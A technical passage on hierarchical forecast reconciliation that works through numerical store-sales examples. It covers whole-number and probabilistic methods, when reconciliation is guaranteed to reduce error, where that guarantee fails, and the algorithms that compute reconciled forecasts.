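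Absolute loss doesn't always find the smallest set of changes. Ge and colleagues tested it on random problems with 30 equations and 120 unknowns. When the solution had four nonzero entries and the matrices consisted of zeros and ones, absolute loss recovered it about 80% of the time, and a local method with $p = \tfrac12$ about 95%. So a method can do better in practice even if it isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum. However, aggregation constraints aren't random matrices, so these rates may not carry over.

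*Automobile demand forecasting* requires the forecasts themselves to be whole numbers, because demand for one car variant in one market can be so low that an error of one car is a substantial share of it. The paper uses an absolute loss, so the problem isn't hard on a network.

### Moving probability between whole-number outcomes

For small counts, a forecaster may want the probability of each outcome, such as the chance that a store sells nothing all week. Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang (2023), in *Discrete forecast reconciliation*, reconcile these probabilities directly. Suppose two stores each sell 0 or 1 units, so the total is 0, 1 or 2. The three numbers can be combined in 12 ways, but the store sales add up to the total in only four. Separate forecasts for the three series put some probability on the other eight, and the method moves it to the four that add up.

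The method can move probability from each impossible combination only to the nearest coherent ones, measured by total absolute change. For example, if store A sells 0, store B sells 1 and the total is 0, the probability can go to "no sales" or to "store B sells 1 and the total is 1". The method chooses the splits that minimise the average Brier score on past data. This score is the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual outcome, 0 for the rest). The splits can be fractions, so this is a convex quadratic programme.

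The number of combinations now makes the problem hard. Four series with values from 0 to 4, plus their total, have 10,625 combinations, and training took 26 minutes even with a stepwise version that splits the hierarchy into small pieces. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only for small to moderate hierarchies.

The test of the stepwise version used 665 slow-selling Walmart products, with stores grouped by state. The Brier score for the whole hierarchy, multiplied by 100, was 62.74 for the base forecasts, 55.63 for the new method, 55.87 for bottom-up and 55.64 for the frequencies of past outcomes. Bottom-up also rules out impossible combinations and scored almost as well as the new method, so nearly all of the gain comes from ruling them out.

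### Conditioning on the total

*Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu, 2022) reconciles forecasts by reweighting probabilities instead of minimising a distance. It multiplies the probability that the bottom-level forecasts give to each outcome by the probability that the forecast for the total gives to its sum, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose sales in each half of a year are 0 or 1, with all four outcomes equally likely, and the annual forecast gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to totals of 0, 1 and 2. The reconciled probabilities are 0.417 for no sales, 0.167 each for a sale in only the first half and a sale in only the second, and 0.25 for a sale in both.

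If the original two-store forecasts are the means of independent Poisson distributions, this method gives reconciled means of $(109.29, 63.75, 45.54)$. These are very close to the relative entropy answer, $(109.54, 63.90, 45.64)$.

For larger hierarchies, a sampling version called BUIS (bottom-up importance sampling) draws sales from the bottom-level forecasts and gives more weight to draws whose sums fit the forecasts for the aggregates. *fable.intermittent* (2026) makes such methods available in forecasting software and includes a worked example with 118 pasta products, four brands and a total.

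*Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* proposes a quicker method. It computes the distribution of the sum of the bottom-level series, then reweights ("tilts") it so that its mean equals the aggregate's own forecast. The bottom-level forecasts don't change. This does not reconcile Poisson forecasts, because a tilted Poisson distribution is still Poisson. In the two-store example, tilting lowers the sum's mean from 120 to 100 but leaves the stores' means at 70 and 50, so the result is the incoherent base forecast. On weekly syphilis cases in US states, the method's joint accuracy was within 1% of BUIS's, but its scores are essentially those of unreconciled forecasts. Tilting the stores' joint distribution instead would give coherent means of $(100, 58.3, 41.7)$, which is the top-down forecast with forecast shares.

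## Is the closest coherent forecast more accurate?

The closest feasible forecast never has a larger total error than the base forecast if three conditions hold: the outcome adds up, the outcome lies within the bounds, and the same weighted squared distance measures both adjustments and errors. The error of a single series can still increase. If any condition fails, reconciliation can increase the total error too.

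### Why the total squared error cannot rise

Let $y$ be the outcome and write $\|d\|_W^2 = d'Wd$ for the weighted squared length of a vector. The claim is a version of Pythagoras' theorem for convex sets:

$$\|y-\hat y\|_W^2 \;\ge\; \|y-\tilde y\|_W^2 + \|\tilde y-\hat y\|_W^2 .$$

The left side is the error of the base forecast. The right side is the error of the reconciled forecast plus the squared adjustment, so reconciliation reduces the error by at least the squared adjustment.

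To prove it, start at $\tilde y$ and move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards $y$. Both points are feasible and the feasible set is convex, so the new point is feasible too. Its squared distance from $\hat y$ differs from that of $\tilde y$ by

$$-2\varepsilon\,(\hat y-\tilde y)'W(y-\tilde y) + \varepsilon^2\|y-\tilde y\|_W^2 .$$

This can't be negative, because $\tilde y$ is the closest feasible point. For small $\varepsilon$ the first term dominates, so $(\hat y-\tilde y)'W(y-\tilde y) \le 0$. Expanding the square of $(y-\tilde y)+(\tilde y-\hat y)$ then gives the inequality.

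The base forecast for the two stores was $(100, 70, 50)$, and equal weights gave $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$. The squared adjustment is 133.3.

| Outcome | Squared error, base | Squared error, reconciled |
|---|---|---|
| (120, 70, 50) | 400 | 266.7 |
| (100, 60, 40) | 200 | 66.7 |
| (90, 50, 40) | 600 | 466.7 |

The error falls by exactly 133.3 each time. Without bounds the inequality is an equality, so a forecaster knows the size of the improvement before anything is sold, but not how large the remaining error will be. Any forecast error splits into a part that adds up and a part that doesn't, and reconciliation with equal weights removes only the second part. If an unforeseen storm cuts sales at both stores by a tenth, the resulting errors add up and reconciliation can't reduce them.

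A binding limit can make the improvement larger. With store A limited to 60 units, the reconciled forecast was $(105, 60, 45)$, the squared adjustment was 150 and the limit had a shadow price of 5. Each unit that store A sells below the limit adds twice the shadow price, or 10, to the improvement. If the outcome is $(100, 55, 45)$, the squared error falls from 250 to 50, a reduction of $150 + 5 \times 10 = 200$.

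The guarantee covers only the sum over all series. In the first row of the table, store A's forecast was exactly right, and reconciliation gives it an error of 6.67. Any method that changes a series' forecast can make it worse, because the original value might have been correct. The only exception is a base forecast that breaks a limit, since the outcome can't equal it.

Van Erven and Cugliari (2015), in *Game-Theoretically Optimal Reconciliation of Contemporaneous Hierarchical Time Series Forecasts*, derived a method with this guarantee from a game. The forecaster picks a forecast $z$, and an opponent picks the feasible outcome $y$ that maximises the change in squared error, $\|y-z\|_W^2-\|y-\hat y\|_W^2$. If the forecaster picks the closest feasible point $\tilde y$, the change is at most $-\|\tilde y-\hat y\|_W^2$. If the forecaster picks any other $z$, the opponent can make the change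 larger than this by picking $y = \tilde y$. So the closest feasible forecast is the only one that achieves the best guaranteed improvement.

In *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction*, Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved the guarantee for projections onto the coherent vectors, without requiring unbiased base forecasts. But reconciliation doesn't remove bias that is itself coherent, so it makes sense to correct bias separately. On Australian tourism data, they found that correcting bias before reconciling was more accurate than doing either alone.

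### Shortcuts have no such guarantee

Adding a correct bound can't make the forecast less accurate either, provided the solver finds the exact optimum. The bounded solution is the closest feasible point to the unbounded solution as well as to the base forecast, so the same inequality applies.

The shortcuts for negative forecasts lack this property. In the earlier example with a base forecast of $(10, 15, 1)$, suppose store A sells 5 units and store B sells none.

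| Forecast | Values | Squared error for (5, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (10, 15, 1) | 126 |
| Reconciled, no bounds | (12, 13, −1) | 114 |
| Exact optimum with a bound at zero | (12.5, 12.5, 0) | 112.5 |
| Set to zero, add up again | (13, 13, 0) | 128 |

Here the shortcut is slightly worse than not reconciling at all, despite its good average results in Girolimetto's experiments.

### When outcomes break the rules

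Recorded outcomes don't always add up. Head office might subtract returned goods while the stores don't, giving recorded figures of $(100, 70, 50)$. The base forecast then matches the record exactly, and reconciliation raises the squared error from 0 to 133.3. The remedy is to make the definitions consistent or to add a series for returns.

False bounds are probably a more common problem. Suppose a planner enters a limit of 50 units for store A, based on an old delivery schedule, and the outcome is $(120, 70, 50)$. The closest feasible forecast, $(100, 50, 50)$, has a squared error of 800, twice that of the base forecast. Small mistakes do less damage. With a limit of 60, which is still 10 units too low, the squared error is 350, compared with 400 for the base forecast and 266.7 with no limit. In this example, reconciling is less accurate than keeping the base forecast if the limit is below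 about 58.5.

### When errors have different weights from adjustments

Forecasters often reconcile with one set of weights and then report errors with another. Usually they reconcile with MinT, which weights adjustments by the inverse covariance, and then give every series equal weight in the evaluation.

With error variances of 50, 100 and 50, MinT gave $(105, 60, 45)$. Suppose the outcome is $(130, 80, 50)$:

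| Measure of squared error | Base | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by inverse variances | 19 | 17 |
| Unweighted | 1,000 | 1,050 |

The weighted error falls by 2, the weighted squared adjustment, but the unweighted error rises. The original MinT paper argued from the weighted inequality that MinT forecasts are at least as good as the base forecasts. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* points out, following Panagiotelis and colleagues, that this conclusion holds only if the error measure uses the same weights.

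It also gives a limit on how much the unweighted error can grow. If the reconciled forecast is $M\hat y$, the error is multiplied by at most the largest singular value of $M$, which is the most that $M$ can stretch any vector. This value is 1 for equal weights and larger for every other projection. For the MinT weights above it is about 1.06, so the squared error can rise by at most 12.5%.

Bottom-up can multiply the error by up to $\sqrt3$, and the running example can reach this limit. If the outcome is $(100, 60, 40)$, head office's forecast was right and both stores' forecasts were 10 units too high. The base forecast has a squared error of 200, while the bottom-up forecast, $(120, 70, 50)$, has a squared error of 600. With ten stores instead of two, bottom-up could multiply the squared error by eleven, because errors in the same direction add up in the total.

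A forecaster who cares more about some series than others can therefore choose the weights to match. If the total matters four times as much as each store, the forecaster can give it four times the weight in the adjustment, and the squared error weighted the same way can't rise.

### Absolute error and the factor of two

The proof used the expansion of a square, which other norms don't have. For any norm, though, the triangle inequality gives a weaker bound:

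$$\|y-\tilde y\| \;\le\; \|y-\hat y\| + \|\hat y-\tilde y\| \;\le\; 2\,\|y-\hat y\| .$$

The second step holds because the outcome is feasible, so it can't be closer to the base forecast than $\tilde y$ is. Reconciliation therefore at most doubles the error, provided the same norm measures adjustments and errors.

With absolute error as the loss, the increase in error can reach the factor of two. Suppose the base forecast is $(3, 0, 0)$ and the outcome is $(3, 3, 0)$. The base forecast has an error of 3. One of the closest coherent forecasts is $(3, 0, 3)$, which gives the missing 3 units to the wrong store and has an error of 6. The error also nearly doubles when the optimum is unique. If store B has a weight of 0.99 and the other series have a weight of 1, $(3, 0, 3)$ is the only optimum and the weighted error rises from 3 to 5.97.

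The largest error can rise as well. For the two stores, minimising the largest change also gave $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$. If the outcome is $(120, 50, 70)$, reconciliation raises the largest error from 20 to 26.67. The total squared error still falls by 133.3, as it must.

More commonly, forecasters reconcile with squared loss and report absolute errors. In the first row of the earlier table, where the outcome was $(120, 70, 50)$, reconciliation reduced the squared error from 400 to 266.7. But it raised the total absolute error from 20 to 26.67, because it replaced one error of 20 with three smaller ones. So a higher mean absolute error after least squares reconciliation doesn't imply a bug or contradict the theorem.

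### Relative entropy keeps the guarantee

Squared distance isn't the only loss with a Pythagorean inequality. For a strictly convex, differentiable function $\Phi$, the Bregman divergence is

$$d_\Phi(y,x) = \Phi(y)-\Phi(x)-\nabla\Phi(x)\cdot(y-x).$$

It measures how far $\Phi(y)$ lies above the tangent drawn at $x$. The function $\Phi(x)=\sum_i x_i^2$ gives squared distance, and $\Phi(x)=\sum_i x_i\log x_i$ gives relative entropy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that if $\tilde y$ minimises $d_\Phi(\tilde y,\hat y)$ over a closed convex set, then every $y$ in the set satisfies

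$$d_\Phi(y,\tilde y) \;\le\; d_\Phi(y,\hat y) - d_\Phi(\tilde y,\hat y).$$

Because these divergences aren't symmetric, the adjustment loss must take the reconciled forecast as its first argument, and the error must take the outcome as its first.

With relative entropy, the two-store answer was $(109.54, 63.90, 45.64)$. If the outcome is $(120, 70, 50)$, the error falls from 1.879 to 0.968. The difference is 0.911, which is exactly the adjustment loss. (The theorem assumes that the gradient of $\Phi$ is bounded, which fails for relative entropy at zero. The inequality still holds if the base forecasts are positive and some positive forecast is feasible.)

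Predd and colleagues were interested in probabilities. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a wider event that must happen whenever the first one does. These probabilities are incoherent because a part can't be more likely than the whole. Under the Brier score, the closest coherent forecast gives both events a probability of 0.75, and it has a lower penalty in every possible case:

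| What happens | Penalty, original | Penalty, closest coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Only the wider event | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 |

Their main theorem is that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast is strictly better in every case, and that no coherent forecast can be improved on in this way. The same is true of sales forecasts. If the base forecast is already feasible, the outcome might equal it exactly, so no other forecast is certain to do at least as well.

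The theorem holds if the forecasts come from a convex set that contains every possible outcome. The outcomes themselves don't have to form a convex set, so they can be events that either happen or don't, or sales in whole units. But the theorem can fail if the forecasts must also be whole numbers. Suppose the base forecast for the total, store A and store B is $(1, 0.5, 0.4)$. The closest coherent forecast in whole numbers is $(1, 1, 0)$. If store B sells the unit instead, the outcome is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the squared error rises from 0.61 to 2. With fractions allowed, the error would have fallen slightly, to 0.607.

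### Constraints that are not linear

An unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force. If a statistical office forecasts all three, the forecasts should satisfy this nonlinear constraint. The coherent vectors then form a curved surface, which isn't a convex set, so the proof no longer applies.

In *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) work out when reconciliation is still guaranteed to reduce the error. Suppose the surface is the boundary of a convex region. If the base forecast lies outside the region, the plane that touches the surface at the closest point separates the forecast from all the possible outcomes, so reconciliation reduces the error whichever one occurs. If the base forecast lies inside the region, there is no such guarantee.

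When the constraint is a curve, good forecasts tend to lie inside it. Suppose one series is always the square of the other, so outcomes lie on the parabola $z_2=z_1^2$. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so a forecaster who predicts each series by its mean ends up on or inside the parabola. For example, suppose $z_1$ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, so $z_2$ is always 1. The best separate forecasts are 0 and 1, and their total squared error is always 1. The parabola has two closest points to this forecast, $(0.71, 0.5)$ and $(-0.71, 0.5)$. Reconciling to either one gives a squared error of 0.34 half the time and 3.16 the other half, for an average of 1.75, which is 75% higher than without reconciliation.

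Expected values satisfy linear constraints but usually not nonlinear ones, so a forecast of means can be incoherent and still be the best possible forecast.

Nespoli and colleagues suggest a test for such cases. Reconciliation reduces the error exactly when the outcome is closer to the reconciled forecast than to the base forecast. A forecaster can draw many possible outcomes from a forecast distribution on the surface, count how often this happens, and reconcile only when it is likely, though the test's reliability depends on how accurate the distribution is.

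Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, instead prove that reconciliation improves the forecast for every coherent outcome inside a ball around $\tilde y$. The ball's radius is the distance from $\tilde y$ to the nearest coherent point that is equally far from $\tilde y$ and $\hat y$.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the outcomes lie on the ellipse $y_1^2 + y_2^2/100 = 1$ and the base forecast is $(0.1, 0)$. The closest coherent point is $(1, 0)$. The coherent points equally far from the base forecast and $(1, 0)$ are near $(0.55, \pm 8.35)$, so the ball has a radius of about 8.4. The outcome $(-1, 0)$ is inside the ball, but reconciliation raises the error for that outcome from 1.1 to 2. The proof assumes that any coherent point in the ball can be reached from $\tilde y$ along the surface without leaving the ball,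 but both routes along the ellipse to $(-1, 0)$ leave it. The theorem is correct for outcomes that can be reached without leaving the ball.

The result for convex regions doesn't cover ratios, because the surface on which one series equals the ratio of two others is saddle-shaped. The evidence for reconciling ratios is empirical. Girolimetto and colleagues tested reconciliation on US mortality rates by age and place, and on Australian unemployment rates by place. It was more accurate than both forecasting the rate alone and dividing the numerator's forecast by the denominator's. The gains were statistically significant when the weights accounted for the covariance of the errors.

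*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole forecast distributions. Reconciliation generally improved accuracy on Swiss population ratios and Australian tourism ratios. Conditioning the distribution on the constraint was much faster and slightly more accurate than moving each draw to its closest coherent point.

### Certain improvement and average improvement

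Projecting with equal weights reduces the total unweighted squared error every time the base forecasts disagree. MinT gives each series the lowest expected squared error that any projection can achieve, but its forecast for a particular week can be worse than the base forecast.

The following expected squared errors are for the two stores with unbiased, uncorrelated errors and the variances from before.

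| Forecast | Total | Store A | Store B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Equal weights | 38.9 | 55.6 | 38.9 | 133.3 |
| MinT | 37.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 125 |

If the errors are normally distributed, MinT has a higher total unweighted squared error than the base forecast in about 19% of weeks. Reconciling with equal weights never gives a higher error than the base forecast, although its average error is higher than MinT's.

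Equal weights can make the forecast of a single series much less accurate. Suppose head office's forecast of the total has an error variance of 4 and each store's forecast has an error variance of 100. Equal weights then raise the expected squared error of the total from 4 to 24, because the total absorbs a third of a gap that comes mostly from the stores' errors. The sum of the expected squared errors across all three series still falls, from 204 to 136. MinT lowers the error of the total very slightly, to 3.92, and roughly halves those of the stores. I expect most companies would prefer MinT here.

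Equal weights can be optimal on average even when one store's sales are far more volatile than the other's. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* splits each error into how far the outcome is from its expected value and how far the forecast is from that value. The first part always adds up across the hierarchy, so it contributes a term $S\Omega S'$ to the covariance $\Sigma$, where $\Omega$ is the covariance of that part at the bottom level. This term disappears from $\Sigma C'$ in the MinT formula because $CS=0$. Equal weights are therefore the MinT weights if the forecasts scatter around the true expected values with equal, independent noise.

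MinT's advantage also depends on knowing the error covariance. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* gives the standard estimate, which subtracts the average past error from each error before computing the covariance, so a forecast with a steady bias looks reliable. Suppose head office forecasts about 20 units too low every week, with almost no variation. The estimated variance of its error is then close to zero, so MinT leaves the total at 100 and cuts both stores to get about $(100, 60, 40)$. If the outcome is $(120, 70, 50)$, the squared error rises from 400 to 600. Correcting the bias first, as Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend, avoids the problem.

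### FlowRec's simulated networks

Sharma and colleagues tested FlowRec on 100 random networks with up to 50 nodes. They generated true values that conserve flow and added Gaussian noise to make base forecasts. They report results for seven forecasting methods, from repeating the last observation to neural networks such as DeepAR and N-BEATS. Bottom-up always increased the root mean square error. The method labelled MinT stayed close to the base forecasts. FlowRec was in some cases at least five times as accurate as the base forecasts for nodes, arcs and paths.

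The Pythagorean inequality implies that every least squares reconciliation with correct constraints can improve on the base forecasts, although the FlowRec paper calls this ability atypical for a reconciliation method.

The comparison with MinT is also less informative than it looks. The experiment used a version of MinT with equal weights and a bound at zero, which must return the same forecasts as FlowRec with squared loss if both have the same constraints and bounds. The large difference in accuracy must therefore come from differences in the constraints given to each program or in how each handled negative values. If the solver enforces it exactly, a correct bound at zero can't make the forecasts less accurate, so the bound alone shouldn't explain MinT's lower accuracy. The most likely explanation is that MinT was given the constraints of a tree, as in the paper's opening illustration,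 but the description of the experiment leaves this unclear.

A simple rule helps to judge the fivefold figure. Suppose the errors of $n$ series are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and $m$ of the series can vary freely. The expected total squared error of the base forecasts is $n\sigma^2$. Equal weights project the errors onto a space of dimension $m$, which leaves $m\sigma^2$. Reconciliation therefore multiplies the root mean square error by

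$$\sqrt{m/n}.$$

For the two stores this is $\sqrt{2/3}=0.82$. A fivefold improvement requires $m/n = 1/25$, or 24 other series for every free one.

In FlowRec, the paths are the free series, and the nodes and arcs are the others. A network with 50 nodes and 100 arcs needs at least $100-50+2=52$ paths to produce every flow that obeys conservation. With 52 paths, the rule gives $\sqrt{52/202}=0.51$, so the error falls by about half at best, and by less if there are more paths.

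The improvement can be fivefold if the list of paths is short. A fully connected network with 50 nodes has 2,450 arcs, and with only 100 permitted paths the rule gives $\sqrt{100/2600}=0.196$. Most of the arcs might then lie on no path, and the constraints would set their flow to zero. This would also fit the finding that FlowRec's advantage over the base forecasts grew as the networks became denser. A company that knows which few routes its goods take would benefit similarly from any least squares method that uses this knowledge. But if the list omits routes that goods do take, the outcomes break the constraints and the guarantee no longer applies.

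The rule also explains why bottom-up forecasting did so badly. The error on an arc used by 100 paths is the sum of 100 independent errors, so it is typically ten times the error of the arc's own base forecast.

### FlowRec on real data

On a smaller set of Australian tourism series, FlowRec matched the accuracy of MinT, as expected when both use equal weights and the same hierarchy. Both improved on the base forecasts for four of the forecasting models. The bottom-up method matched them for two models and was much worse for the other five. Sharma and colleagues report the same pattern for their other data sets.

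The rule suggests how much improvement to expect on these benchmarks if the errors were independent and equally large:

| Data | Series | Free series | Expected reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tourism, small | 89 | 56 | 21% |
| Australian tourism, large | 555 | 304 | 26% |
| Australian labour | 57 | 32 | 25% |
| Wikipedia page views | 199 | 150 | 13% |
| San Francisco Bay Area traffic | 207 | 200 | 2% |

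Real errors are correlated and differ in size. Much of the error in a tourism forecast comes from changes that affect many regions at once, and those errors add up, so the actual reduction from equal weights is probably smaller. None of these hierarchies has close to 24 aggregates for each free series, so the simulated gains are a poor guide to what a retailer with an ordinary hierarchy would see.

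## Computing the answer, and updating it

When the hierarchy is a tree and the problem has squared loss, a diagonal weight matrix and no bounds, an algorithm can compute the closest coherent forecast exactly in two passes over the series, one from the bottom level to the top and one back down. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of series.

### Two passes over a tree

We can read $1/w_i$ as the variance of the base forecast for series $i$. On the way up, each parent has two estimates of its value: its own base forecast and the sum of its children's estimates. The method averages the two, weighting each by its precision, which is one over its variance.

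Let $z_i$ be the combined estimate for series $i$ and $v_i$ its variance. At the bottom level, $z_i = \hat y_i$ and $v_i = 1/w_i$. For a parent $i$ with children $j$, let $c_i = \sum_j z_j$ be the sum of the children's estimates and $V_i = \sum_j v_j$ its variance. Then

$$\frac{1}{v_i} = w_i + \frac{1}{V_i}, \qquad z_i = v_i\left(w_i\hat y_i + \frac{c_i}{V_i}\right).$$

At the top, the combined estimate is the reconciled forecast. On the way down, each parent's reconciled value differs from the sum of its children's estimates, and the children share this gap in proportion to their variances:

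$$\tilde y_j = z_j + \frac{v_j}{V_i}\,(\tilde y_i - c_i).$$

For the two stores with equal weights, the store forecasts sum to 120 with a variance of 2, and head office's forecast is 100 with a variance of 1. The precisions are ½ and 1, so the reconciled total is $(100 + 60)/1.5 = 106.67$. This is 13.33 less than 120, so each store's forecast falls by 6.67 and the reconciled forecasts are $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$, as before.

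The earlier three-level example had a total of 1, children of 10 and 1, grandchildren of 5 each and weights of $1/\hat y_i$. The grandchildren sum to 10, which matches their parent's forecast, and this sum has a variance of 10. Combining the two leaves the parent's estimate at 10 and halves its variance to 5. The two children then sum to 11 with a variance of 6, and combining this with the total's forecast gives a total of 2.43, which is 8.57 below the children's sum. The smaller child absorbs a sixth of this difference, which lowers it from 1 to the −0.43 found earlier.

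The method is exact for the same reason as the dynamic programme for whole numbers. Let $F_i(x)$ be the lowest total loss for series $i$ and all the series below it when series $i$ takes the value $x$. Under squared loss, this function is a parabola with its minimum at $z_i$, so the method can store two numbers for each series instead of a whole table. Splitting a value among the children to minimise their total loss adds their variances, and including the parent's own loss adds precisions.

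Hay and colleagues (2010), in *Boosting the Accuracy of Differentially-Private Histograms Through Consistency*, gave these two passes for counts with random noise added to protect privacy. They assumed equal variances and a tree in which every parent has $k$ children and all bottom-level series are equally deep. A node whose subtree has $l$ levels, including its own, then gives its own count a weight of

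$$\frac{k^l - k^{l-1}}{k^l - 1}$$

and its children's sum the rest. With two stores and two levels, this weight is ⅔.

Cumings-Menon and Zhuravlev (2024), in *Least Squares Estimation For Hierarchical Data*, extended the method to unequal variances and to nodes that hold several numbers each. This covers some crossed groupings, including the earlier example of a company whose two stores sell tea and coffee. The company and each store are nodes that hold two numbers, one for tea and one for coffee. Each node has forecasts for tea, coffee and their sum, which gives the nine series in that example. The variances become $2 \times 2$ matrices, and the two passes otherwise work as before. Errors can be correlated within a node but must be independent between nodes.

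They applied the method to the noisy counts from the 2020 US census, which include 2,016 numbers for each place, one for each combination of housing type, voting age, Hispanic origin and race. The smaller of the two main data sets has more than 10 billion unknowns, too many for the usual matrix formula. The problem would be harder for a retailer with 100,000 products in every store, because a general covariance matrix for one store would have 10 billion entries.

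### Bounds and other losses in the same two passes

With bounds, $F_i$ is still convex but no longer a single parabola, and we can describe it by its slope. When a parent's value is split in the best way, all the children that aren't at a bound have the same slope, because otherwise moving a little from one child to another would reduce the loss. So for each slope $\lambda$, we can find every child's value and add them up.

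Suppose store A can sell at most 60 units. At slope $\lambda$, store A's value is $70 + \lambda$ or 60, whichever is smaller, and store B's is $50 + \lambda$. Store A reaches its limit when $\lambda = -10$, at which point the stores sum to 100. If $x$ is the sum of the stores, the slope of their combined loss is therefore

$$\frac{x - 120}{2}\ \text{ for } x \le 100, \qquad x - 110\ \text{ for } x \ge 100.$$

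The total's own loss has slope $x - 100$. The two slopes cancel at $x = 105$, where $\lambda = -5$, so store A gets 60 and store B gets 45. The KKT conditions gave the same bounded answer earlier.

Each series adds at most two breakpoints to these slopes, one for each bound, so $n$ series add at most $2n$. Merging the breakpoints takes about $n\log n$ steps for each level of the tree. This gives the exact non-negative solution, which Hay and colleagues left to future work. They instead used a heuristic that sets any subtree with a negative total to zero.

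Other convex separable losses only change the slopes. Under absolute loss with equal weights, the stores' combined slope is −1 below 120 and +1 above it, and the total's slope is −1 below 100 and +1 above it. The two slopes cancel between 100 and 120, which is the range of tied totals found earlier. Huber loss has a piecewise linear slope, so it works like squared loss with extra breakpoints. For other powers the slopes are curved, and the solver has to find $\lambda$ numerically.

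### Flow algorithms for networks

Two trees joined in a network have no single top to work down from, so the two passes don't apply directly. Without bounds, minimising squared loss on a network is mathematically the same as finding the currents in an electrical circuit. Each series is a wire whose resistance is its weight, each discrepancy is a current fed into a node, and the adjustments are the currents in the wires. In the two-store example, 20 units of current enter at the company node and flow to the outside node through three wires of equal resistance, so each wire carries 6.67.

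This problem has had a near-linear algorithm since Spielman and Teng's work of 2004, as Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*. (Near-linear means proportional to the number of arcs, apart from some logarithms.)

Absolute loss gives a minimum-cost flow problem with linear costs, once each series has two parallel arcs. Here $n$ is the number of nodes, $m$ the number of arcs, $U$ the largest capacity and $C$ the largest cost. The main running-time bounds, leaving out some logarithms in the first, are:

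| Algorithm | Time |
|---|---|
| Cost scaling (Goldberg and Tarjan, 1990) | $mn$ |
| Interior point (Daitch and Spielman, 2008) | $m^{3/2}\log^2 U$, with further logarithms |
| Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022) | $m^{1+o(1)}\log U\log C$ |

The last bound is called almost linear, because the extra $o(1)$ in the exponent shrinks to zero as the network grows. Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues (2026), in *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles*, simplified the algorithm and made the extra factor explicit. If the capacities and costs are at most some fixed power of the network's size, the time is

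$$m \cdot e^{O(\log^{20/21} m\,\log\log m)}.$$

This result is theoretical. If the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, the second factor would be about 80 trillion for a network with a million arcs. *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (2026) gives a combinatorial algorithm that runs in almost-linear time, but only on dense networks. Aggregation networks are usually sparse, since each series adds only one arc.

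Schätzle and colleagues made the first practical version of the 2022 algorithm. It starts from a flow that obeys conservation and repeatedly pushes more flow around a cycle. In the two-store network, one such cycle raises the total and store A by the same amount, so the forecast stays coherent at every step. The algorithm chooses cycles that reduce the cost without pushing any arc too close to its capacity. To find them, it keeps a tree connecting all the nodes and checks the cycles formed by adding one arc.

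They compared it with two established solvers on twelve families of test networks. Its running time grew more slowly than theirs on two families and at a competitive rate on five. On one family of grids, it grew as $m^{1.04}$, compared with $m^{1.48}$ for the established solvers. But its constant factors are larger.

For most forecasters, the obvious choice is an older method, network simplex. Schätzle and colleagues describe it as particularly fast for networks of up to a few thousand nodes, with cost scaling faster beyond that. The Australian tourism network discussed earlier is well within network simplex's range.

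Squared loss with bounds has convex costs, which rise faster the further a forecast moves. The standard method is capacity scaling, described in the textbook *Network Flows* by Ahuja, Magnanti and Orlin (1993). The algorithm first moves flow in large steps along the shortest paths, then repeatedly halves the step size and corrects the result. To find an answer in whole units, it needs at most about $m$ shortest-path calculations for each step size, or about $m\log U$ in total. In theory, the 2022 algorithm also solves problems with separable convex costs to high accuracy in almost-linear time.

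### Interior points, projections and ADMM

General solvers work for any set of adding-up constraints. Four of these solvers are easy to compare on the two-store example with store A limited to 60 units, where the exact answer is $(105, 60, 45)$.

An **interior-point method** replaces each bound with a penalty that grows without limit as the value approaches the bound.

1. Start inside all the bounds and choose a penalty strength $\mu$.
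2. Minimise the adjustment loss plus the penalty, here $-\mu\log(60 - \tilde y_A)$, subject to $C\tilde y = 0$. Each attempt requires solving a system of linear equations.
3. Reduce $\mu$ and repeat from the latest answer.

With $\mu = 10$, the answer is $(104.30, 58.59, 45.70)$. With $\mu = 1$ it is $(104.91, 59.81, 45.09)$, and with $\mu = 0.1$ it is $(104.99, 59.98, 45.01)$.

**Alternating projection** deals with the two kinds of constraint in turn.

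1. Clip every value to its bounds.
2. Replace the result with the closest coherent vector, using the closed formula.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing and satisfy the bounds closely enough.

Clipping $(100, 70, 50)$ gives $(100, 60, 50)$, and the closest coherent vector to that is $(103.33, 56.67, 46.67)$. This satisfies every constraint, so the method stops. But its squared distance from the base forecast is 200, compared with 150 for the exact answer. Each step finds the point closest to the latest vector rather than to the base forecast. Clipping removed 10 units from store A, and no later step restores any of them, even though store A ends up 3.33 below its limit.

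Repeated projection finds the closest point if both sets are planes or other linear subspaces, but bounds don't form a subspace. The result also depends on the order of the steps. If we make the forecast coherent before the first clipping, the method converges to $(105, 60, 45)$ in this example, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

**Dykstra's algorithm** fixes the problem by remembering what the clipping removed.

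1. Add back the amount removed by the previous clipping.
2. Clip to the bounds and record the amount removed this time.
3. Replace the result with the closest coherent vector, and repeat.

The amount removed from store A is 10 in the first round, then 6.67 and 5.56, and it approaches 5, the shadow price found earlier for the capacity.

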